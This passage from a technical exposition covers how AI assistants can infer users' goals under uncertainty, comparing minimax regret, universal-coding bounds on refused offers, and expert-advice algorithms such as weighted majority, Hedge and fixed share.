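A minimax assistant can guard against poor evidence about the effects of its help, rather than about the user's goal. Behpour and Ziebart (2015), in *A Minimax Robust Approach for Learning to Assist Users with Pointing Tasks*, consider a computer that chooses where the cursor starts without knowing which object on the screen the user wants. Their method uses probabilities for the targets but assumes the worst case for how long the user will take. An adversary picks the completion times, which must match certain averages in past data. The resulting estimate follows Fitts's law, which says that pointing takes longer when the target is far away or small. It also adds a penalty that is largest for starting positions the system has rarely tried. The paper illustrates the calculation but does not test it on users.

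In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) proved that if an assistant must follow one fixed policy for every user, even the minimax policy can have arbitrarily large worst-case regret. In their test game, a user and an assistant moved around a grid of 25 squares with two kinds of fruit, each of which the user might like or dislike. The assistant lost points for bumping into the user or getting too close. The fixed minimax policy avoided both fruits and kept out of the user's way, so it didn't help even when the user liked the fruit.

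Across 441 types of simulated user, assistants that inferred the user's tastes from their movements did much better in the worst case than the fixed minimax policy. That policy did poorly because it could not respond to evidence, not because of minimax reasoning. The fixed policy with the best *average* result could not respond to evidence either, and it also avoided both fruits. The tree-rank strategy does respond, because it reconsiders its offer after each move.

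Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained software to cooperate with partners it had not encountered in training. They set up the training as a game in which the assistant learned to do well with the current mix of training partners, while an opponent shifted the mix towards the partners the assistant handled worst. One version identified these partners by low scores and another by high regret. They trained a third policy on a uniform mix of partners.

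They tested the policies in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, and in a game in which two cooks prepare soup. These are the results with unfamiliar partners:

| Game | Training method | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Maximin score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
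| Prisoner's dilemma | Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Uniform mix | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Cooking | Maximin score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Cooking | Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Cooking | Uniform mix | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |

The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is clearer because the researchers could calculate everything exactly. Compared with the uniform mix, training for minimax regret lowered the average score by about 1% and the largest regret by almost a quarter. The maximin policy shows Wald's problem in practice. Its worst partner always betrayed it, so it trained mainly against betrayal and never learned to respond to cooperation.

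In the cooking game, both minimax methods also scored higher on *average* than the uniform mix, even with the training partners. A fully trained uniform policy should have had the best average with those partners, so at least part of the minimax methods' advantage must come from faster learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mix worked like a curriculum. The results come from three training runs, and all the partners were software.

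### How much caution costs

Minimax strategies can be too pessimistic. In the corridor, a regret of one is worse than it sounds because, if the log is right, nine visitors in ten need only one door, and the minimax assistant never opens it for them.

Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin and can come close to the best average result. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with random costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the largest regret led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimizing the largest cost. The best possible average, for someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely, is 0.325. However, this test favored minimax regret because there was no lopsided prior to ignore. In the corridor, if the log is right, ignoring it raises the average number of refusals from about 0.11 to 1.

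### Dependence on the list of goals

A minimax assistant needs no probabilities, but someone still has to decide which goals it considers, and an unlikely goal counts as much as a likely one. Suppose an assistant sets a thermostat for someone who might prefer any temperature from 16 to 26 degrees, and regret is the distance between the setting and that preference. The assistant chooses 21. If a designer adds 30 degrees as a possible preference, the assistant chooses 23, however rare that preference is.

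Only the two extreme preferences affect the answer. Anderson and Zachary proved more generally that when a decision consists of choosing *n* numbers, and the costs or regrets are suitably well behaved, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. They argue that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Tree rank is less sensitive to some additions, such as more rooms at the end of the corridor, which leave the guarantee unchanged. But if room 1 turned out to be a lobby with two further rooms, both ways forward from the start would have rank 1, and the guarantee would rise to two refusals.

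Most remedies bring back some information about probability. Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping extreme scenarios around more central ones and requiring each extreme to be less likely than its central scenario. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) keeps a set of possible probability distributions but gives less credible ones less weight.

Another approach is to make the list dense enough that every real partner behaves much like a listed one. Villin and colleagues proved that if every real partner is within a distance ε of a listed one, the worst-case regret rises by less than ε × *T*² × the largest reward in one step, where *T* is the number of steps. This bound can be very loose. In their prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.5, three rounds and a top reward of 5, it allows an increase of 22.5 points, although nobody can earn more than 15. The actual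 increase was about half a point.

### Options that nobody chooses

An assistant that minimizes its largest regret can also change its choice when an option it doesn't use becomes available. Suppose the file program gains a button that opens the archive, which saves 10 seconds for someone who wants the contract and nothing for someone who wants the report. The largest regret is now 10 seconds for recent files, 9 for the search box and 10 for the archive. An assistant that doesn't randomize therefore switches from recent files to the search box.

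This violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maximin does not have this problem, because adding an option does not change the payoffs of the others. Minimax regret can even rank *x* above *z*, *z* above *y* and *y* above *x* when it compares them in pairs. Anderson and Zachary warn that this invites manipulation, because any option that is the outright best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds the right decoy. The concern is practical, since Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help choose which parts of its network to reinforce.

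A decoy can change the choice only if, in some scenario, it is better than every existing option. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, includes this weaker form of independence among the principles used to derive minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that it rules out interference from any option that is simply worse than another. Adding a useless button would therefore not change the file assistant's choice.

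Stoye also treats violations of full independence as the sign that someone is choosing without definite probabilities. Consistent with this view, Anderson and Zachary show that a regret-based rule that varies smoothly and always respects independence must amount to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. An assistant that judges itself by regret must therefore either accept a prior or let options it doesn't choose affect its decisions.

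The choice is easier in the helper-action model. The oracle already earns a point at every step, so adding a new kind of offer cannot raise the oracle's score or change the regret of existing strategies. The objection matters more when the best possible help varies from goal to goal, as it does in the file example.

A minimax plan made in advance may also no longer look best after new evidence arrives. The tree-rank strategy avoids this because at every node it minimizes the refusals still to come. For more general problems, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives principles for a version of minimax regret whose plans remain acceptable as evidence arrives. This version uses a single probability distribution for what the decision-maker will observe, and a set of distributions for what remains unknown after each observation. An assistant using it would assign definite probabilities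 to what people do while remaining uncertain about why they do it.

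## What a wrong prior costs, by the theory of universal coding

A minimax assistant gives up some help to guard against wrong information about people, while a Bayesian assistant uses the information and accepts the risk. Guessing goals from a bad prior is much like compressing text using the wrong letter frequencies, and data compression theory gives a limit on how much harm the mistake can do.

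### Codes and probabilities

A binary code gives each item in a set a name made of 0s and 1s. In a prefix code, no name is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each name ends without commas. For example, the names 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code. If 01 replaced 11, a reader who saw 010 could not tell whether it meant 0 then 10, or 01 then 0.

Short names are scarce. If one item has the name 0, every other name must begin with 1, so this one name takes up half of the available space. A name with two digits takes up a quarter, and a name with *L* digits takes up 2⁻ᴸ. These shares cannot overlap, so they cannot add up to more than 1. This rule is Kraft's inequality:

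Σ 2^(−*L*(*g*)) ≤ 1

Conversely, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out, a prefix code with a given set of whole-number lengths exists whenever the lengths satisfy the inequality. Eight items can all have three-digit names, because 8 × 1/8 = 1. If one of them gets a one-digit name instead, it uses 1/2 of that total. The other seven must share the remaining 1/2, so most of them need four digits or more.

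The shares behave like probabilities, so every prefix code corresponds to a distribution. Conversely, a distribution *q* gives item *g* a name of log 1/*q*(*g*) bits, rounded up. Rounding hardly matters for long messages, because a coder can name a whole sequence together and round up only once, which adds at most one bit.

Now suppose that items really occur with probabilities *p*, but the coder built the code from *q*. The average length of a name is

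Σ *p*(*g*) log 1/*q*(*g*) = Σ *p*(*g*) log 1/*p*(*g*) + Σ *p*(*g*) log (*p*(*g*)/*q*(*g*)) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term is the entropy, which is the average code length when the coder uses the right distribution. The second is the relative entropy, which is the extra length added by using the wrong one. It is never negative, so no code is shorter on average than the one built from *p*.

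*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that a coder can use the code for *q* simply as a strategy, without believing that *q* generated the data. An assistant can likewise use a uniform prior to get a guarantee, even if it doesn't believe that all goals are equally common.

### The limit on refused offers

Under the coarsened-posterior rule, each refusal rules out at least half of the prior probability of the goals still consistent with the person's responses. A person with goal *g* therefore refuses at most log 1/*q*(*g*) offers, where *q*(*g*) is the assistant's prior probability for *g*. This bound equals the length of the codeword for *g* in a code built from that prior.

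That limit holds whether or not the prior is right, so averaging it over the true goal distribution *p* gives

expected refusals ≤ Σ *p*(*g*) log 1/*q*(*g*) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

Fern and colleagues proved this for every helper-action problem. With a correct prior, it reduces to the earlier entropy limit.

They also applied the result to a uniform prior, which gives every goal a probability of 1/|*G*|. The person then refuses at most log |*G*| offers, *whatever the goal is*. Since refusals come in whole numbers, the limit is 4 for 16 goals, 9 for a thousand and 19 for a million. This guarantee holds for each person individually, and the assistant doesn't need to know which goals are popular.

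An informed prior can lower the limit for the goals it makes more probable, but it raises the limit for others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Kraft's inequality implies the same trade-off in coding, where shorter names for common words require longer names for other words.

### The corridor when the log is wrong

In the corridor with sixteen rooms, the Bayesian assistant relies on a log from another floor, where visitors entered nine in ten of the rooms they reached. Suppose visitors on this floor are equally likely to want any of the rooms.

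The true goal distribution now has an entropy of 4 bits, and its relative entropy from the assistant's prior is about 21 bits, so the theorem limits the average number of refusals to about 25. The actual average is 7.5, because a visitor to room 1 refuses no offers, a visitor to room 2 refuses one, and so on up to fifteen for room 16.

The prior still makes the assistant do worse than one that picks a door at random before each decision, which would average only about 4.2 refusals.

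The opposite mistake does much less harm. An assistant with a uniform prior opens the corridor door at every step, because most of the remaining rooms lie further along. It gets at most one refusal per visitor.

| Assistant's prior | How visitors really choose | Limit on average refusals | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the log | As in the log | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| From the log | All rooms equally | 25.1 | 7.5 |
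| Uniform | As in the log | 4 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | All rooms equally | 4 | 0.94 |

In this layout, the uniform prior leads to the same offers as the minimax strategy. That is partly luck, since in other layouts an assistant that counts goals can be refused more times than the minimax assistant.

### Why a bit is not a refusal

The limits in the table are all well above the actual averages. We can see why by writing a visitor's responses as a string of digits, with 0 for an accepted offer and 1 for a refusal. If the assistant always opens the corridor door, visitors to rooms 1, 2 and 3 produce the strings 1, 01 and 001. The sixteen strings form a prefix code for the rooms.

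Every digit adds to the length of a codeword, but only the 1s, which stand for refusals, count against the assistant. The assistant also learns from accepted offers, since each one in the corridor rules out a room. It can therefore keep all sixteen visitors to at most one refusal each, even though a prefix code can have only two one-digit codewords. Each refusal uses up at least one bit of the goal's code length, though bits can also be used up without a refusal.

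In some tasks, each bit can lead to a refusal. In the balanced tree of forks with 16 goals, any assistant that doesn't randomize is refused four times for at least one goal, so log |*G*| is the best general limit that depends only on the number of goals.

The two measures also differ because code length depends on how confident the prior is, whereas the offers depend only on which move has the largest total. If visitors in the log had entered 51% of the rooms they reached, instead of 90%, the assistant would make the same offers and still average 7.5 refusals when visitors choose evenly, but the limit would fall from 25.1 to 8.6. If they had entered 49%, the assistant would open the corridor door every time. The average would drop to 0.94 refusals, but the limit would fall only from 8.6 to 8.3.

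A large relative entropy is therefore a sign that a prior could do a lot of damage, but it does so only if the error changes the offers.

### Learning a person's habits

A wrong prior that stays fixed can add extra bits on every task. In the four-folder example, building the code with the probabilities in the wrong order gave a relative entropy of 0.875 bits. Over 1,000 tasks, that adds 875 bits to the limit on refusals, even though the person's choices would have revealed the mistake early on.

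An assistant that helps the same person repeatedly can do better by updating its prior after each task. Suppose the assistant starts task *t* with a prior *q*ₜ based on the earlier tasks, and the person's goal turns out to be *g*ₜ. Adding up the limits for *n* tasks gives

total refusals ≤ Σ log 1/*q*ₜ(*g*ₜ) = log 1/(*q*₁(*g*₁) × *q*₂(*g*₂) × … × *q*ₙ(*g*ₙ))

The product on the right is the probability the assistant gave to the person's whole history of goals, and its negative logarithm is the length of that history in the matching code. A method that compresses people's histories well therefore gives a good limit on refusals. The coder and the assistant face the same difficulty, since both must choose a method before they know what the history will be.

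Universal codes deal with this. In the simplest case, a designer has a short list of candidates, say eight typical user profiles, each a distribution over goals. Someone compressing a finished history could use 3 bits to name the profile that fits it best, then encode the history with that profile's code. This "two-part" code is at most 3 bits longer than the best profile's own code.

An assistant that must predict goals before it has seen the full history can use a Bayesian mixture. It gives each profile a weight, predicts with the weighted average of the profiles' predictions, and after each task raises the weights of the profiles that predicted the goal well. If profile θ starts with weight *w*(θ), the mixture assigns any history at least *w*(θ) times the probability that θ assigns it. The mixture therefore needs at most log₂(1/*w*(θ)) more bits than θ to encode that history. With eight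 profiles of equal starting weight, that is at most 3 extra bits in total, however many tasks there are.

Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, credit this result for finite classes to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that the mixture also never needs more bits than the two-part code with the same weights. However, the mixture is only guaranteed to stay within 3 bits of the best of the eight listed profiles, which is worth little if none of them resembles the person.

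### Paying for what there is to learn

Without a list of profiles, any distribution over the goals could describe the person's habits. Information theorists measure the loss from not knowing the true distribution by the redundancy, which is the expected number of extra bits a code uses compared with one built from that distribution. The redundancy equals the relative entropy between the true distribution of whole histories and the one the assistant's predictions imply.

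The least possible redundancy depends on how much a history reveals about the person. Mutual information measures this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another. Suppose a designer assigns weights *W* to the habits people might have. In Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, the proof of a lower bound starts from a standard identity:

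average redundancy = (mutual information between habits and history) + (relative entropy of the assistant's predictions from the mixture with weights *W*)

The second term is zero if the assistant predicts with that mixture, and positive otherwise. The first term doesn't depend on the assistant. On average, an assistant therefore needs at least one extra bit of code length for every bit of information in the history about the person's habits.

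This holds for any weights, including those that maximize the mutual information. That maximum is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the person's habits and whose output is the history. The smallest worst-case redundancy equals this capacity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits this result, the redundancy–capacity theorem, to Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko. The weights that achieve this capacity play the same role as the least favorable prior in the minimax theorem.

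Consider a single task with eight possible goals. Some people might always want the same goal, which gives eight possible habits, one for each goal. If these habits are equally likely, one task reveals which one the person has and so provides 3 bits of information. The capacity is therefore at least 3 bits. It is also at most 3 bits, because a uniform prior has a redundancy of 3 − H(*p*), which never exceeds 3 bits. The capacity is thus exactly 3 bits, which equals the log |*G*| limit for one task.

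Neri Merhav and Meir Feder showed a stronger version of the theorem, described in *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013), under which the minimax code is also close to the best possible for most of the other sources in the class. This largely answers the worry that the worst case may be too unusual to be worth preparing for. "Most" depends on the weights that achieve the capacity, so a designer with good reason to expect particular habits can still do better.

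### The worst history

Redundancy is an average over the histories a person might produce. A stricter standard counts the extra bits for each history separately, compared with the best fixed distribution in hindsight, which is given by the frequencies in that history. Researchers also call this difference regret, but they measure it against the best fixed prior rather than the oracle assistant.

In 1987, Yuri Shtarkov found the method that minimizes the largest number of extra bits. Suppose a person has two tasks, and the goal for each is either A or B. If the history is AA, the best fixed distribution in hindsight puts all its probability on A, so AA has a probability of 1. The same reasoning gives BB a probability of 1 under its own best distribution. For AB or BA, the best fixed distribution is an even split, which gives each history a probability of 1/4.

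An assistant cannot use these four numbers as its predictions, because they add up to 2.5. Shtarkov's method divides each by the total, so AA and BB each get 0.4, and AB and BA each get 0.1. Every history then takes log 2.5 ≈ 1.32 extra bits. Any other distribution gives at least one history a lower probability, and that history takes more than 1.32 extra bits. This method is called normalized maximum likelihood, and the logarithm of the total is the minimax regret.

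The method is hard to use in practice because the assistant must know in advance how many tasks there will be and compute a total over every possible history. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) describes it mainly as a benchmark, which people often avoid using directly because of the computation involved.

Counting is much easier. Raw frequencies would give a probability of zero to any goal the person has not yet had, so counting rules add a small amount to every goal's count. Laplace's rule adds 1, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule adds 1/2. If there are eight goals and the person has had one task, with goal A, Laplace's rule gives A a probability of 2/9, or about 22%, for the next task, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives it 1.5/5, or 30%.

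Both rules are Bayesian mixtures over all possible habits. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule starts from the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to habits where a small change is easier to detect. With two or more goals, the Jeffreys prior favors people who nearly always want the same thing.

| Method | Extra bits for AA | Extra bits for AB | Most extra bits with 8 goals and 1,000 tasks |
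|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 1.32 | 1.32 | about 30 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 1.42 | 1.00 | about 33 |
| Laplace | 1.58 | 0.58 | 57.5 |

Both counting rules do worst when the person always has the same goal. Strong habits are common, so the difference between the last two figures could matter in practice.

### How the cost of learning grows

For *k* goals and *n* independent tasks, the cost of learning someone's habits grows like

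((*k* − 1)/2) log *n*

*About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets* (2014) gives this rate for the minimax redundancy. There are *k* − 1 probabilities to learn, since the last one follows from the others. With *n* observations, one can estimate each probability only to within about 1/√*n*, and stating a number that precisely takes about log √*n* bits, which is half of log *n*.

With 8 goals and 1,000 tasks, the formula gives 3.5 × log 1,000, or about 35 bits in all. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, include the constant terms, which lower the total to about 30 bits against the best distribution in hindsight. Against the true distribution, the average is about 25 bits. They also explain that the Jeffreys prior falls slightly short of the minimax because it gives too little weight to the most extreme habits. A correction that adds weight there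 removes the shortfall as *n* grows.

Most of this cost comes early. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, cites a bound on the expected relative entropy of Laplace's rule after *n* tasks, whatever the true distribution:

E[D(*p* ‖ *q*)] ≤ log (1 + (*k* − 1)/(*n* + 1))

With eight goals, this is 0.71 bits after 10 tasks, 0.10 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000.

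The choice between a fixed prior and one that learns from scratch depends partly on the number of tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the minimax overhead of learning averages 0.03 bits per task, and few fixed priors are that accurate. Over the first ten tasks, Laplace's rule can add up to 14 bits, or 1.4 per task. A fixed prior borrowed from other people could be quite inaccurate and still give a better limit over those ten tasks.

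The number of extra bits can still be much larger than the number of refusals. Suppose the eight goals lie at the ends of a balanced tree, and the person always wants the same one. Laplace's rule can add 57.5 bits over 1,000 tasks, but the person refuses at most three offers, all in the first task. After that, the goal they chose has the highest count, so every offer leads towards it.

Extra bits can also understate the extra refusals. Suppose a person at a single fork wants the left-hand goal 51% of the time. An assistant that knew this would always offer the left and meet about 490 refusals in 1,000 tasks. One that offers whichever side has been more common so far would meet about 7 more on average, although learning adds only about 5 bits. The limit still holds, because the entropy alone allows almost 1,000 refusals, but a designer can't use it to tell how close a learning assistant will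 come to one that knew the person's habits from the start.

### Unlucky histories and long lists

The bound for Laplace's rule is an average over the histories a person might produce, but a particular history can be misleading. For example, a folder the person opens once a month may not appear in the first fifty tasks. Mourtada worked out how large the relative entropy can be at any chosen confidence level. The best achievable guarantee is worse by a logarithmic factor than standard large-sample theory suggests. A rule can reach it only if the amount it adds to each count depends on the confidence level the designer wants. Laplace's rule is optimal among rules that ignore the confidence level.

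Long lists of goals are a more obvious problem. With 10,000 folders and 100 past tasks, the bound for Laplace's rule is still 6.6 bits per task. But most people use only a small share of their folders. Mourtada also proposes a rule that sets the bonus from the data, and its guarantee depends on how many goals the person effectively uses, not on the length of the list.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to language models, which learn to predict text by minimizing its code length. In the experiments, small models learned only the facts that appeared most often in the training data, and larger models gradually picked up rarer ones. If the same is true of goals, an assistant built on such a model could predict what people want well on average but poorly when their requests are unusual.

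### Habits that depend on circumstances

Counting goals assumes that each task is an independent draw from the same distribution, but someone may open the budget folder on Mondays and the photo folder at weekends. Liu and colleagues extended Shtarkov's result to predictions that use such context. Because a person's earlier goals can influence which contexts come up later, the researchers arranged the possible contexts in a branching tree. For each path through the tree, they took the highest probability that any predictor in the class gives to the outcomes on that path, then added up these probabilities. The minimax regret is the logarithm of the largest total that any tree produces. They also derived the strategy that achieves this regret, for any class of predictors and any finite set of outcomes.

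Context gives an assistant more to learn, but learning it may take few extra bits. Aggarwal studied yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds depend on a long series of earlier random inputs, with a known limit *r* on how strongly each one can matter. The usual estimate adds about half of log *n* bits for every unknown influence. Aggarwal proved that an influence need add no more than half of log (1 + *m r*²) bits, where *m* is the number of predictions it affects. For *m* = 1,000, an influence with a limit of 1 adds at most about 5 bits, and one with a limit of 0.01 adds at most 0.07. An assistant can therefore take many weak clues into account without adding many bits, as long as it knows beforehand that they are weak.

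Simplifying assumptions can increase the number of extra bits needed while learning. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* (Grünwald and de Rooij, 2018) compares mixtures with the "plug-in" method, which predicts each outcome using the single distribution that best fits the past. If the true distribution belongs to the assumed family, both methods use about half of log *n* extra bits for each unknown quantity, where *n* is the number of outcomes. If it doesn't, the mixture's excess over the best member of the family still grows at that rate. For families with one unknown quantity, the plug-in method's excess is multiplied by the true variance divided by the variance that the best member predicts.

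Suppose an assistant uses the plug-in method to predict how many copies someone wants to print, with a one-parameter family such as the Poisson distributions. If the variance of the numbers is three times what the best-fitting member predicts, the leading term of the extra code length over 1,000 tasks rises from about 5 bits to 15. If the person always wants four copies, the method settles on the right average after one task, and the extra code length barely grows after that. Plain counting over a finite list of goals avoids this mismatch in variance because it allows for every possible distribution over the list.

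The best default prior also depends on the purpose. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) examines a statistical testing problem in which the Jeffreys prior does not give the smallest worst-case regret, even though it is nearly optimal for coding.

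## Slips and changing goals, by the theory of expert advice

The limits based on code length hold only if the person never makes a move that is wrong for their goal. The coarsened-posterior rule permanently drops a goal as soon as one action doesn't fit it, so a single wrong button press removes the person's actual goal.

Suppose a user is sorting 200 photos, and for each one the assistant highlights either "keep" or "delete". A correct highlight saves the user a little effort, and a wrong one adds none. Each photo shows people, places, food or receipts, and the user wants to either keep or delete all photos of each kind, which makes 16 possible goals. This user wants to keep only people and places, but deletes the first photo of a person by mistake. The assistant drops the eight goals that involve keeping people, including the right one. When the user keeps the next photo of a person, the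 assistant drops every goal it had left, so after two photos it has no basis for further highlights.

### From halving to weighted majority

Research on prediction with expert advice deals with this problem. A learner makes a series of predictions using a pool of "experts", which can be any predictors, and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. Fern and colleagues note that their helper-action model is closely related to earlier such work by Nick Littlestone. An offer is a prediction of the person's next action, and a refused offer counts as a mistake. Each possible goal can serve as an expert that predicts what someone with that goal would do next.

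The halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each of its own mistakes removes at least half of them, so if one of *N* experts is perfect, it makes at most log *N* mistakes. When the person has one acceptable action out of two, this is the coarsened-posterior rule with a uniform prior. But if every expert makes at least one mistake, the algorithm eventually eliminates them all, as Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, point out. Their alternative reduces an expert's influence after a mistake without removing it. The simplest version works like this:

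1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each possible action, the assistant adds up the weights of the experts that predict it, and offers the action with the largest total.
3. After the person acts, the assistant halves the weight of every expert that predicted something else.

Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives a short proof that this limits the number of refusals. Let *W* be the total weight, which starts at *N*. Whenever the person refuses an offer, the experts that were wrong hold at least half of *W*, and halving their weights removes at least a quarter of it. After *M* refusals, *W* is therefore at most *N* × (3/4)ᴹ. An expert that has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of 2⁻ᵐ, and *W* cannot be smaller than that. So 2⁻ᵐ ≤ *N* × (3/4)ᴹ, which means that

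*M* ≤ (*m* + log *N*) / log (4/3) ≈ 2.41 (*m* + log *N*)

For the expert that stands for the person's actual goal, *m* is the number of slips. The limit holds even if someone places the slips to do the most damage. Blum's proof is for two possible actions, but it also works for more, because the action the person takes never has more weight than the one the assistant offered, and so has at most half of the total.

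Suppose the person sorting photos slips twice, deleting the first photo of a person and keeping the twentieth receipt. The assistant updates the weights after every photo and highlights "keep" when there is a tie.

- At the first photo of a person, the weights are tied, so the assistant highlights "keep" and the person refuses. The goals that involve keeping people lose half their weight.
- At the second, "delete" leads by two to one, so the person refuses again. The weights are now level, and later photos of people cause no refusals.
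- At the first photo of food and the first receipt, a tie leads the assistant to highlight "keep", and the person refuses both times.
- At the twentieth receipt, the assistant correctly highlights "delete", but the person slips. The earlier deletions outweigh this slip, so the next offer is right.

The person refuses five offers, well within the limit of 14. An oracle assistant would have two offers refused, one for each slip, so the regret is 3. The count measures agreement with what the person does, so an offer that matches a slip counts as accepted even though it doesn't help the person.

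Bayes' rule would halve a weight for someone who picks the wrong one of two actions a third of the time. Few people slip that often when sorting photos, but the guarantee holds even if the assumed slip rate is wrong.

Allowing for slips does weaken the guarantee for someone who makes none. With 16 goals, the limit rises from 4 refusals to 9. A designer can adjust this trade-off by multiplying weights by some other factor β after a mistake. Littlestone and Warmuth's general limit is

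*M* ≤ (log *N* + *m* log 1/β) / log (2/(1 + β))

This is about 1.2 log *N* + 3.9*m* with β = 0.1, which suits careful people, and about 13.5 log *N* + 2.1*m* with β = 0.9, which suits people who slip often. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996) showed in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* that an assistant that doesn't randomize can get a better worst-case limit by using sums of binomial coefficients as weights.

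Long lists of goals need not be a problem. If *k* of the *N* goals each fit the person's actions with at most *m* exceptions, Littlestone and Warmuth replace log *N* in the mistake bound with log (*N*/*k*), so adding near-duplicates of every goal does no harm. The list can also be infinite. If goal number *i* starts with a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), the weights add up to 1, and log *N* becomes log (*i*(*i* + 1)), which is only about 20 for the thousandth goal. No computer can store infinitely many weights, so Littlestone and Warmuth add goals gradually as mistakes accumulate. With these starting weights, however, the number of goals in use can grow exponentially with the number of mistakes.

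### Hedge and the prior

An assistant that doesn't randomize cannot guarantee that it will make fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Suppose one expert always predicts "keep", another always predicts "delete", and the person always does the opposite of what the assistant offers. The assistant is wrong every time, but one of the experts is wrong at most half the time.

Randomizing avoids this. In a version Blum describes, the assistant picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight and offers what that expert predicts. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about 1.39*m* + 2 ln *N* with β = 1/2, and 1.15*m* + 4 ln *N* with β = 3/4. For someone with 16 possible goals who slips 100 times in 1,000 choices, these limits are 144 and 126 refusals, compared with 250 without randomizing. An oracle would be refused 100 times.

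Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1, so that help can be partly useful. Their algorithm, Hedge, multiplies an expert's weight by β raised to the power of its loss. The experts can start with unequal weights that add up to 1, which Freund and Schapire compare to a prior. If an expert starts with weight *w* and has a total loss of *L*, Hedge's expected loss is at most

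(*L* ln (1/β) + ln (1/*w*)) / (1 − β)

If β is close to 1, this is roughly *L* + (1 − β)*L*/2 + ln (1/*w*)/(1 − β). The second term is the cost of overreacting to slips, which grows as β falls. The third is the cost of moving weight to the right expert too slowly, which grows as β approaches 1. The total loss over *T* choices is at most *T*, and choosing β to balance the two costs on that basis gives

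regret ≤ √(2*T* ln (1/*w*)) + ln (1/*w*)

The expert for the person's actual goal makes the same offers as the oracle, so the same limit applies to regret against the oracle.

The table compares this limit with the one for the coarsened-posterior rule, which eliminates goals. Room 16 in the corridor has the smallest weight, which comes from the log from another floor.

| Starting weight of the person's goal | Most refusals when ruling goals out, if the person never slips | Limit on Hedge's expected regret over 1,000 choices, however often the person slips |
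|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 38 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 77 |
| One in a million | 19 | 180 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 49 | 297 |

Lowering the starting weight from 1/16 to 10⁻¹⁵ raises the limit for ruling goals out about twelvefold, but raises Hedge's limit less than fourfold. Both limits depend on the logarithm of the starting weight because each piece of evidence multiplies the weights, so even a tiny weight can recover fairly quickly. Hedge's limit also has a square root because an assistant that expects a poor prior can partly make up for it by updating faster. The regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the starting weight.

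The prior matters more in short interactions. Over ten choices, the limit is about 4 for a goal with weight 1/2 but about 10 for a goal with weight 1/16, which guarantees nothing. The prior also matters relatively more when the person is careful. If the assistant knows that the person will slip at most ten times, ten can replace *T* in the formula, and the limit is then about 10 for a goal with weight 1/16 and 30 for a one-in-a-million goal.

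The figures in the table also assume that the designer chose β for a goal of that weight. If the designer chose it for a weight of 1/16, the limit for a one-in-a-million goal rises from 180 to about 236. Hedge also needs full feedback, meaning that after each choice the assistant must learn how well every expert would have done. In the photo example, the person's action reveals this.

### Goals that change

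People also change their minds. Suppose the person sorting photos keeps a hundred photos of people and then decides to delete the rest. Each time the person kept one, the assistant halved the weight of the goals that involve deleting photos of people, so it would take a hundred deletions for those goals to regain equal weight with the goals that involve keeping them.

Tracking regret measures how well an assistant copes with such changes. It compares the assistant with a sequence of experts that can switch a limited number of times, not with one fixed expert. Littlestone and Warmuth's solution was to stop reducing any weight that had already fallen below a certain share of the total. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed an alternative, fixed share, which redistributes a small part of the weight after every update. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012),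 in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the rule as

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/*N*

where the updated weights add up to 1 and α is a small number that the designer chooses. With 16 goals and α = 0.01, no goal's weight can fall below 1/1,600. The eight goals that involve deleting people therefore always have at least 1/200 of the total between them. If each deletion halves the weight of the other eight, they take the lead after at most eight deletions instead of a hundred.

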